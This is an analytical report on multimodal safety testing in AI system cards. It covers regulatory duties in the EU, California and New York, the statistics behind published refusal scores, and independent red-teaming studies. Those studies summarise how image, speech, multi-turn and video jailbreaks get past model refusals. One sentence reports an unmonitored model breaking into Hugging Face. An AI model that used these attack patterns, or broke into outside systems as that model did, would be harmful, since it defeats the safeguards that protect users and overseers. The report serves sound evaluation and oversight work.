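Leaving the pictures out of a test could make a model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions make no sense without a picture, and a model would get 60% of all the questions right with the pictures. Without them, it might still answer 36 of the other 60 questions correctly, but only eight of the 40 by guessing. Its score would then be 44%, below a warning threshold of 50%.

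Anthropic used VCT and figure questions from LAB-Bench when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's 2026 system cards include either test. Both measure a model's ability, while Amazon's chemical-structure test checks which requests a model answers.

Google treats multiple-choice results as indirect evidence because the knowledge tested is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It also considered early results from an outside trial in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some with only the internet. It is unconfirmed whether participants could photograph their experiments and ask a model about them. If they could, the trial would test the danger of image input more directly than any multiple-choice test.

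Evaluations that use audio are rarer. The only confirmed example among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic is OpenAI's 2024 study of how much GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions.

### Clearing a voice model by testing another model

Instead of running dangerous-capability evaluations on a voice model, a developer may argue that a more capable model has already passed them. Google DeepMind used this argument for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026. It had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, its most generally capable model at the time, and found that it reached none of the critical levels. Because it had also found Flash Live to be less capable, Google DeepMind concluded that Flash Live was unlikely to reach them either. The card does not give the scores behind this comparison, and the three audio benchmarks it reports have no results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

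The argument is sound when the voice model is no better than the reference model at any task that matters for the threshold. Writing an exploit or planning work with a pathogen depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning, and speech adds little to either. If the stronger reference model can't give enough help to reach the threshold, a weaker voice model probably can't either.

Relying on one model's test results for another is safer when both are versions of the same model. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then checked that the final version had no material change in capability, and ran some extra tests on it as a precaution. The Flash Live card does not mention a similar spot check on the voice model.

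The argument is weaker when speech gives a model an ability that the reference model lacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro replies in text, whereas Flash Live can hold a spoken conversation in real time. One of Google's critical levels concerns a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. A voice model could be worse at mathematics than the reference model but better at manipulating vulnerable people over the phone, and a comparison of general capability would not detect that difference.

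The limited evidence on this point favours Google. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and marginally medium for text. An attacker can also connect a text model to text-to-speech software, so a built-in voice may add less danger than it seems to. But OpenAI's study is two years old and measured political opinions, and people may respond differently to attempts to take their savings. Google DeepMind already studies manipulation through one-to-one conversations between people and its models, and could run the same study by text and by voice.

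A clearance can also become outdated. The Flash Live card came out three weeks before Google introduced tracked capability levels, so it does not show whether the model falls below those lower thresholds. The reference models are getting closer to the critical levels. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical level, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some experts obtained accurate and actionable information on every stage of both scenarios tested.

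Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3.7 Flash below the critical level, partly because experts had to steer the model towards certain details. But the model was close to that level. If Google DeepMind concluded that a future voice model was also below it by comparing the two, a small error in the comparison could make that conclusion wrong.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither GPT-Live voice model could plausibly count as High in any tracked category "when operating without delegation". In the product, GPT-Live does delegate work to stronger models, so the judgement about severe risks covers only the voice models by themselves. The card's audio safety scores cover the voice models with delegation.

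For cybersecurity, OpenAI relies on the fact that GPT-Live cannot run code and has few tools of its own. This is a good reason while those limits last, and OpenAI promises to reassess before it enables more tools. OpenAI did not run its self-improvement evaluations because GPT-Live was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests. That is also reasonable if GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below High, since speech hardly helps a model automate AI research, but the card does not give GPT-5.5 Thinking's rating.

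OpenAI's case is weakest on biology. OpenAI argues that GPT-Live inherits a flagship model's safeguards when it uses that model, and OpenAI has added monitors that can end a call. But the flagship model may receive the request from GPT-Live, not directly from the user. If GPT-Live condensed a long, evasive conversation into one innocent-looking question, the flagship model would not receive the context that might have made it refuse. The system card does not describe what GPT-Live passes on, and it gives no score for hazardous biology requests. OpenAI could convert its existing biology prompts into speech, play them to GPT-Live and score the final spoken reply.

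Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. GPT-Live is much less likely to cause that kind of incident, but the case shows the risk of skipping a check because a model seems too limited to need it.

### What the laws require

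A duty to list a model's inputs is much weaker than a duty to test them. A developer can meet the first by writing "text, images, audio" on a form. The main rules differ on both points:

| Rule | Must developers list inputs? | Must they test particular inputs? | Who receives the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Testing is compulsory for the riskiest models, but the Act does not specify inputs | AI Office on request; companies that build on the model get a shorter version |
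| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, where relevant to a systemic risk | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California SB 53 | No, only outputs | No | The public |
| New York RAISE Act | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include "the modality (e.g. text, image) and format of inputs and outputs". Developers must give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Annex XII requires similar information for companies that build the model into their own products. Neither annex requires developers to publish this information.

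The Act places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is such a model. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it does not mention modality. A developer that attacked a multimodal model only through text would have to argue that this was enough to identify and reduce the systemic risks.

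The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its form for documenting a model has separate entries for input and output modalities. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", which is the clearest call for non-text tests in any of these rules. For example, a signatory that considers photographs useful for making a biological weapon would have to test the model with photographs.

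The word "relevant" leaves much to the developer, who is the first to judge which modalities matter. One developer might decide that audio is relevant to manipulation but not to biology, and another that it is relevant to neither. The AI Office can question that decision, but outsiders may never see the reasoning.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, and the examples they must consider include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. Image tests matter most for harms like these, but the developer decides whether the harms amount to a systemic risk for its model.

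Signatories record their assessments in a model report for the AI Office. They must publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a full set of audio test results and include none of them in its public system card.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators. The main exceptions are when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, and when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed. In the second case, the developer also doesn't need to publish a summary of the model's report.

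This second exception resembles the argument for clearing Flash Live, but the Code sets stricter conditions. The new model must not introduce materially different risk scenarios or score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. It must also have no known difference in abilities or use that could foreseeably increase the risk. A live voice could increase the risk of manipulation even if it doesn't affect biological risk, so a developer should compare the models separately for each risk.

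In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of the framework it keeps as a signatory of the Code, and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new document does not mention modality either. OpenAI plans to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will also update a report if a change in how people use the model, or in how OpenAI builds it into its systems, materially increases the risk. Connecting a flagship model to a live voice service could be such a change.

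The document covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking as a risk under its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on how many accounts an operator controls and how the operator uses them. It is less convincing for a persuasive voice, because OpenAI could measure its effect on listeners in a controlled study before release.

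OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the full Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Act still applies to all of them, but Meta has not accepted the Code's commitment on relevant modalities, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include "the modalities of output supported by the frontier model", but the law does not require it to list input modalities.

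Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text. A report that met the minimum could therefore list "text" as the model's only modality and not mention that it accepts video. Google DeepMind's model card, however, lists all four inputs.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require separate results for images or speech. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it still excludes most harm from altered photographs and voice conversations.

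The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later modifications. It could therefore cover a voice model fine-tuned from a very large text model, but not a smaller one trained from scratch. Readers usually can't tell whether the law covers a model because most cards don't state how much computation the developer used.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. This requirement covers only what a framework promises, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, doesn't promise to test images or audio. A regulator would have to rely on a broader commitment, such as OpenAI's promise to use state-of-the-art evaluations for the specific threats it has identified.

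New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the final text repeats California's rule on output modalities, adds one on inputs, or does not mention modality.

### Voluntary reporting standards

Laws and frameworks mainly specify which risks a developer must assess. STREAM, a voluntary standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, covers how to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. Developers that follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored the test, which version of the model they tested and how they tried to bring out its full ability. They also report how people performed on the same test and how the result affected their conclusion about the risk.

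Following the STREAM standard would make many image tests easier to recognise. For example, STREAM calls for a sample question, and a sample from VCT would normally include its picture. It is unconfirmed whether the standard explicitly calls for developers to name the input type. If it does not, a developer could choose a text question as its sample and leave readers unsure whether the other questions include images.

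Google's account of the Gemini 3 Pro biology tests includes some of the detail that STREAM calls for, such as the repeated questions and the comparison with earlier models. Google could add a line stating how many questions included an image and whether the model received it. STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, so it would not apply to tests of photographs of strangers or spoken requests about self-harm.

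## Can the published figures be compared?

Figures from different developers' cards can rarely be compared, because developers count different things and use different prompts. Figures from two cards by the same developer can be just as hard to compare. The safest comparison is between two models in the same table, but readers can't tell whether a difference between them could be due to chance unless the card gives the number of prompts.

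### Three measures

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each answer a different question about harmful requests:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | Share of responses judged safe | Change in the violation rate since an earlier model | Share of responses judged harmless |
| Better result | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Unnecessary refusals | Absent from the image table | Separate row, also as a change | Separate rate on benign requests |
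| Latest image result with confirmed figures | GPT-5.6, August 2026 (the scores for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, are unconfirmed) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Claude 3, March 2024 |

Readers can calculate a relative figure from two absolute ones, but they can't recover either absolute figure from the relative one alone. In its card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The failure rate therefore fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, which would appear in Google's format as −1.5 points.

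Even in the same units, scores depend on how hard the prompts are. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated from ordinary conversations that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. On the deliberately hard text prompts in the July GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed 5.7% of the time on hate, a category that by then included harassment, which is more than 100 times the earlier rate.

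In the July card, OpenAI also estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a fifth of the figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI had changed its method so much that it could not fairly check its own earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

Developers also test different parts of the system. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the model's standing instructions include safety guidance. OpenAI runs its main tests without system-level safeguards, so comparing its scores with a claude.ai result would partly compare a model on its own with a product.

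Figures for different developers' models may come from different tests, even when they appear in the same table. Anthropic generally takes other developers' figures from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards. A comparison is more informative when one developer runs its own test on another's model. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's prompt injection score of 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking too high for a realistic test, and compared it with Anthropic's result for the same model.

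### A worked example: Sol and extremism

In its August image test for extremism, OpenAI gave Sol a score of 0.950 and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant 0.982. It reported no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could plausibly explain a gap of this size. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but its verdict implies an upper limit under three assumptions:

- Each model gave one scored response per prompt.
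- The two models' results are independent samples of equal size.
- OpenAI compared Sol with the June version. It names that version for the text tests, but refers only to "GPT-5.5-Instant" for the image tests.

In a simple test of two proportions at the 5% level, a gap between scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ becomes significant when the number of prompts per model reaches

*n* = 1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

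For Sol, this gives 3.84 × (0.0177 + 0.0475) / 0.032² ≈ 245, so the test would have fewer than about 245 prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.930, and OpenAI describes its regression as having "low statistical significance", a phrase with no fixed meaning. If the gap only just reached significance, the test would have about 118 prompts.

The number of prompts also determines how large the true gap could be. These are approximate 95% intervals for the increase in failures since the June version, in percentage points:

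| Prompts per model | Sol (observed gap 3.2) | Luna (observed gap 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 to 8.2 | −0.4 to 10.8 |
| 245 | 0.0 to 6.4 | 1.6 to 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 4.8 | 3.4 to 7.0 |

With 100 prompts, the result would be "not significant" whether Sol were slightly safer than its predecessor or failed eight percentage points more often, so it does not show that the two are equally safe.

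The assumption of independent samples probably fails, because OpenAI likely gave both models the same prompts. For the text table in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose the June version failed four of 220 prompts and Sol failed 11. The result would depend on how many prompts both models failed, which the published scores don't show. If the models had no failures in common, the *p*-value is 0.12, which is not significant. If Sol failed the same four prompts and seven others, the *p*-value is 0.016.

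Readers can sometimes infer the size of a test from its rounded scores. In the ChatGPT Images 2.5 card, OpenAI reports extremism results of 2.56%, 15.4% and 76.9%, which match 1, 6 and 30 out of 39 prompts, though the true number could also be a multiple of 39. Every extremism score in the text tables for May, July and August fits a set of 53 prompts. If the set has 53 prompts, Sol's fall from 0.943 to 0.906 on extremist text means five failures instead of three, which is little evidence of a weakness.

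The same check on the image scores shows that the three assumptions cannot all be right. With one scored response per prompt, at least 245 prompts are needed to produce scores of 0.982, 0.950 and 0.930. A set of 555 prompts would fit all six extremism scores in the August image table, but the June version would then have 10 failures and Sol would have 28, a clearly significant difference.

OpenAI may have collected several responses per prompt, left some responses unscored or used a stricter significance test. It may also have compared Sol with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.969. That comparison would raise the upper limit from 245 prompts to about 825. The figure of 245 is therefore what OpenAI's verdict would imply under simple assumptions, not an estimate of the test's real size.

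If system cards gave the number of prompts and responses, readers could recover the failure counts, calculate a confidence interval and see whether "not significant" reflects similar models or a small test. They could also pool the categories for a better test of whether Sol is less safe overall than the June version. Sol scored lower in all four image categories, but this is weak evidence of a general decline, because it would happen about one time in 16 if the models were equally safe and the categories independent.

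OpenAI does publish such details for other tests. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists 350 questions for the virology test and 108 for the laboratory protocol test. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a set of fixed jailbreaks.

### What "0.0 points" leaves out

Google DeepMind reports its image result for Gemini 3.8 Flash as a change of 0.0 percentage points from Gemini 3.7 Flash. That figure would be the same whether both models broke the policies in 1% of cases or in 30%.

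Readers also can't add up the changes reported in successive cards, because Google DeepMind revises its tests between them. One card might report the change from model A to model B, and the next the change from B to C on a revised test. The sum equals the change from A to C on the revised test only if the gap between A and B is the same on both tests.

Adding changes reported at different times can produce a large error, as OpenAI's text scores for hate show. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant failed 7.7 points more often than GPT-5.3 Instant. In the August table, both models scored 1.000, and Sol failed 1.8 points more often than either. Adding the two changes would therefore overstate the difference between Sol and GPT-5.3 Instant, giving 9.5 points instead of 1.8.

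A reader can spot that error because OpenAI publishes the scores themselves. In Google's format, the reader would see only the 7.7 and the 1.8. Relative reporting does have the advantage of discouraging readers from comparing scores across different tests. Google could keep that advantage and remove the ambiguity by publishing both models' failure rates on the current test.

Readers also need a clear baseline to interpret a reported change. The table for Gemini 3.8 Flash compares it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the footnote explaining the tone score refers to Gemini 3 Flash.

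### Comparing one developer's cards over time

OpenAI retests older models for new cards and warns that their scores may "vary slightly". On image requests about self-harm, the same models' scores have varied a great deal:

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.936 (December 2025) | 0.984 (July 2026) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.941 (December 2025) | 0.986 (July 2026) |
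| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.993 (May 2026) | 0.871 (August 2026) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.982 (May 2026) | 0.868 (August 2026) |

These shifts can reverse a comparison. Sol scored 0.923 in August, seven points below GPT-5.3 Instant's score in May. In the August table, which includes both models, Sol is 5.2 points ahead.

OpenAI uses the latest versions of older models, so the models may have changed. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a change to the self-harm test is more likely, because the August table lists the model's May and June updates separately and its extremism score stayed at 0.969. A changed test could also explain all of the drop in Sol's self-harm score, from 0.989 in July to 0.923 in August.

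**Graders.** In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking had become worse on self-harm requests with images. When OpenAI examined failures on this test by hand for the December card, it found that the grader had marked some safe responses as unsafe. If the model's true failure rate was 1.6%, as its July score implies, a grader that caught every unsafe response but also flagged about 5% of the safe ones would have produced December's rate of 6.4%. Some of the reported regression may therefore have come from the grader.

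The December image table still included tests for illicit content and attack planning, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 1.000 on both. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says it removed them because its disallowed content evaluations measure the same harms. That justifies the removal only if those evaluations include images, since a text test can't show whether a model recognises a request that depends on a picture. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, has no image table, though OpenAI included that model's image scores in the May card.

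OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, but tested dangerous capabilities at the highest. Each choice suits its purpose, but the card does not show how safely the model responds to harmful images when it reasons at length.

A prompt's wording can affect results as much as the choice of model. In one December test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and measured how often models answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 88.8% of the time when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single number, and 54% of the time when it did not. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the rates were 34.3% and 34.1%. The newer model did worse with both prompts, but the gap between the models was about 55 percentage points with the strict format and about 20 without it.

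Anthropic changes its tests too. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated the ones for longer conversations to keep up with new kinds of misuse. Developers need to make such changes because a test that every model passes no longer reveals much. They could keep old and new scores comparable by running both versions of a test once on the same model and publishing both results.

### The numbers that would make the tables comparable

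For each kind of input and each category of harm, a developer would need to publish:

- the number of prompts and of scored responses per prompt;
- the number of unsafe responses from the new model and from the comparison model;
- the number of prompts on which only the new model failed, and the number on which only the older one did;
- the grader's error rates on a sample checked by people;
- the refusal rate on harmless requests with the same kind of input.

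The table would also need labels for the test version, the reasoning setting and any safeguards in use. When a test changes, the developer should add the older model's score on both versions.

OpenAI must already have most of the counts, because its significance tests require them. The grader's error rates would take more work to measure, but OpenAI has checked some image failures by hand, and Google DeepMind reviews flagged responses.

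Comparing developers would also require running their models on the same prompts with the same grader. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* did this for seven models, using one protocol. Developers could do the same through an outside body that holds a private set of images and recordings, runs every model on it at stated settings, and publishes the failure counts.

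## Do independent tests agree with the cards?

Outside tests broadly agree with the cards that leading models usually refuse plainly worded harmful requests, whether they arrive as text, with a picture or as speech. The tests also reveal weaknesses that the cards barely measure, such as memes with an implied harmful meaning and spoken requests that are risky only because of who is speaking. But these results are now out of date, because newer versions have replaced every OpenAI, Google and Anthropic model named in the studies. No outside result on harmful images, audio or video is confirmed for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

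### The same request with and without a picture

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested whether adding an image makes a harmful request more likely to succeed. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 363 pairs of prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, each pair with a text-only version and a version with an image. Seventeen other people rated the responses for harm on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had produced them.

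Attacks succeeded about 62% of the time against Mistral's Pixtral 12B, 39% against Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, 19% against GPT-4o and 11% against Claude Sonnet 3.5. Text-only prompts worked slightly better overall than prompts with images, though not against Qwen VL Plus. The researchers had expected images to help the attacker.

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, gave the same prompts to the next version of each model, in English and Mexican Spanish. These are the attack success rates in English for both generations:

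| Older and newer model | Text with image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 8.4% → 18.6% | 30.1% → 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 7.0% → 10.9% | 14.3% → 11.6% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61.2% → 45.5% | 63.6% → 55.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 45.4% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 30.5% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that attacks became less successful in three of the four families, including GPT. Most of the decline for GPT comes from adding Spanish. GPT-4o's overall rate of 19.2% covers only English, while GPT-5's rate of 14.7% covers both languages. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was about 18%, close to GPT-4o's.

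Within that total, attacks with images succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o, while text attacks succeeded much less often. Different people rated the two models' responses, but a stricter panel would probably have raised the success rates of both image and text attacks, so the change in raters is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In a February 2026 analysis of the same models, the team had reported higher rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that attacks on both model families had become more successful overall. The later study used nine of the 12 available English-speaking raters, which may explain some of the difference.

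Attacks succeeded less often overall in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (27.8%), but visually explicit attacks were more effective in Spanish, while role-play attacks were less effective. The most vulnerable model was Pixtral Large in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. A developer that tests image inputs only in English could therefore misjudge which attacks are most effective, and which models are most vulnerable, in other languages.

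Two other studies from 2025 found that images or audio did help the attacker. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues tested seven models on 1,900 prompts with an AI grader, and reported far higher failure rates for altered images and audio than for plain text. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič translated prompts into seven languages and found that showing the prompts as images raised attack success rates, especially in less widely used languages such as Slovenian and Czech.

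### Larger tests with images

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* and five other models, from January 2026, is the largest of these image studies. Its authors took 4,852 harmful prompts with images from four public test sets, and 8,138 prompts designed as attacks from three others. An AI grader called Qwen3Guard judged the responses. These are the percentages of safe responses, averaged across the test sets, beside the same models' results for text:

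| Model | Images, ordinary prompts | Images, attacks | Text, ordinary prompts | Text, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.3 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 33.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 75.4 | 88.1 | 41.2 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 82.1 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.0 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 46.4 |

All five models resisted the image attacks better than the text attacks. This doesn't show that images are safer, because the attacks came from different collections and the text attacks may have been stronger. GPT-5.2's 97.2% was measured against fixed image attacks. The authors consider it reasonable to expect similar resistance to attackers who adjust their images after each reply, but they did not test this, and the model's 54.3% on text attacks is a reason for doubt.

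The share of safe responses varied greatly with the type of image prompt. On memes, which often depend on cultural knowledge, it ranged from 55.4% for Grok to 88.7% for GPT-5.2. On SIUO, a set where a harmless picture and harmless text become unsafe together, every model scored at least 87.4%. This is encouraging, but SIUO has only 167 prompts.

SIUO also counts as much in the average as a set with 3,785 prompts. If every prompt had equal weight, Doubao's score on ordinary image prompts would fall from 72.0% to about 66.6%, while GPT-5.2's would hardly change.

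An industry benchmark found less favourable results for attacks with images. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that accept images and have downloadable weights. The share of safe responses fell from 83.3% on ordinary prompts to 58.0% under two kinds of attack. One attack always worked against one model and never against another, so the average depends heavily on which attacks and models the testers choose.

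MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, does not name the models, so nobody can match these results to a card. The benchmark is only partly independent, because its authors include staff from Google, Google DeepMind and Amazon. MLCommons plans to bring the image tests up to the standard of its text tests and to add video.

### Speech

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on speech. It tested GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and three open models, two of them with and without extended reasoning. Its 26,372 items, in English and Chinese, cover safety, fairness and privacy.

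The researchers prepared matching versions of requests with harmful words in text, clear speech and more varied speech. The models still mostly refused when the requests were spoken. Without jailbreaks, GPT-4o-Audio and the open models refused more than 91% of harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in clear speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%).

Longer conversations designed to wear the model down were much more effective, reducing the refusal rate in text to below 15% for most models. The rate fell less in speech, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models more often default to short refusals when they receive audio.

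A model that reliably refuses spoken requests to explain a crime can still expose private information. When a request included a secret such as an account number or password, Gemini 3 Pro repeated or exposed it in 23.9% of text cases and 77.7% of clear speech cases.

The second part of the benchmark uses requests with harmless words. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill. An adult could receive ordinary instructions, but the benchmark expects the model to notice the child's voice and suggest adult help. These are the percentages of responses that acknowledged the risk, by either giving a warning or declining to answer:

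| What the audio reveals | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Text models told about it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 0.0 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 92.5 |
| The speaker is angry | 0.0 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 88.8 |
| The speaker's words are slurred | 2.7 | 40.3 | 76.1 | 100.0 |
| A child is in the background | 0.0 | 32.8 | 42.5 | 99.5 |

The last column gives the safest result from three text models, which favors text in the comparison, but the difference is still too large to dismiss. The audio models had received a general reminder that voices and background sounds might matter. Leading models could also usually identify the relevant detail when asked about it directly, so an inability to detect it does not fully explain the failures.

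The scoring gives no credit to a cautious answer that doesn't mention the child or the slurred speech, so a low score doesn't mean that every response without credit was dangerous. However, GPT-4o-Audio gave direct answers to all of the requests made in a child's voice.

Most of the speech was synthetic, but when the researchers repeated four tasks with human recordings, average scores differed by no more than 3.2 percentage points. This is some evidence that text-to-speech tests, like OpenAI's in 2024, also apply to real voices. It is weaker evidence about poor recordings, because the researchers discarded synthetic clips if transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong.

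Smaller studies also find that the gap between text and speech depends on the model and subject. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared two open models and found only small differences in how toxic their responses were. Microsoft's Phi4 did worse with audio and Alibaba's Qwen2 with text.

In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), most models gave unsafe responses to spoken requests more often than average for privacy or psychological harm, and less often for physical or financial harm. OpenAI's GPT-Live card shows a similar weakness in that model, which scored lowest on emotional reliance and mental health when tested with real users' prompts.

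Government institutes have published little on this subject. In June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced a benchmark on how users probe an AI's identity, covering five languages in text and speech. It does not measure whether the AI answers harmful spoken requests, and it is unconfirmed whether any government institute has published a test that does.

### Video

Outside tests of video offer little help in checking the leading developers' cards. *V-DEAL* (2026) used three public test sets to test six open models, none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its design would work well for testing Gemini, because it compares harmful text alone, a harmful video with a harmful question, and a harmful video with a harmless question. In the last case, the model has to recognise the danger from the video itself.

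*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) reports successful attacks on every model tested. Google's safety tables for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash include no video result to compare with this finding.

### Why refusals carry over only partly

Two studies of open models help explain why a model may refuse a harmful typed request but miss the same danger in a picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that openly harmful text reliably triggers the internal activity that leads to a refusal, but risky combinations of text and images often do not.

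The researchers then tested whether they could trigger a refusal artificially. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with harmful text, called directions, and added them while the model processed image prompts that it had failed to refuse. If *h* is the model's internal state, *v* is the added direction and *R* measures the tendency to refuse, the effect is

Δ = *R*(*h* + *v*) − *R*(*h*)

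Many directions substantially increased the tendency to refuse in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Some increased it more for risky prompts than for harmless ones, so they did not simply make the model refuse everything. The models had learned a way to refuse that also works with images, but the image prompts had not activated it.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) tested models on HADES, a set of harmful images. Every model refused less often when neutral wording replaced an openly unsafe prompt. This fits the same explanation, since the neutral prompt lacked the text that would normally trigger a refusal. Neither study examined OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's closed models, which may work differently.

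### Why the studies disagree

**Choice of prompts.** In 211 of Van Doren and Ford's 363 image prompts (58%), the harmful request was in the text and the picture was harmless. Those prompts mainly tested whether an extra picture distracts the model. In the other 152, the picture contained harmful words or was itself harmful. Derner and Batistič put the request inside the image, so it makes sense that they found a larger effect. Both results are sound, but they cover different kinds of image prompts.

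The main image studies used fixed prompts. The January safety report left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because creating the images takes too long and the results are unstable. That is understandable, but an attacker may have more time than a research team. Models refused far less often in Wang and colleagues' longer conversations, which shows that testing a single exchange can miss a lot.

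**Graders.** Ford and colleagues counted any rating above "not at all harmful" as a successful attack, including responses with only minor, negligible effects. OpenAI's content policy may allow some of those responses. Software graders also make mistakes. On ordinary image prompts, the MLCommons grader passed 5.5% of unsafe responses and failed 9.0% of safe ones. If those error rates applied to the models tested, the reported safe rate of 83.3% would imply a true rate of

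(0.833 − 0.055) / (1 − 0.090 − 0.055) ≈ 0.91

The grader alone could therefore make the models look about eight percentage points less safe than they were. It also used a written description of each image, because many models had shown signs of not understanding the images.

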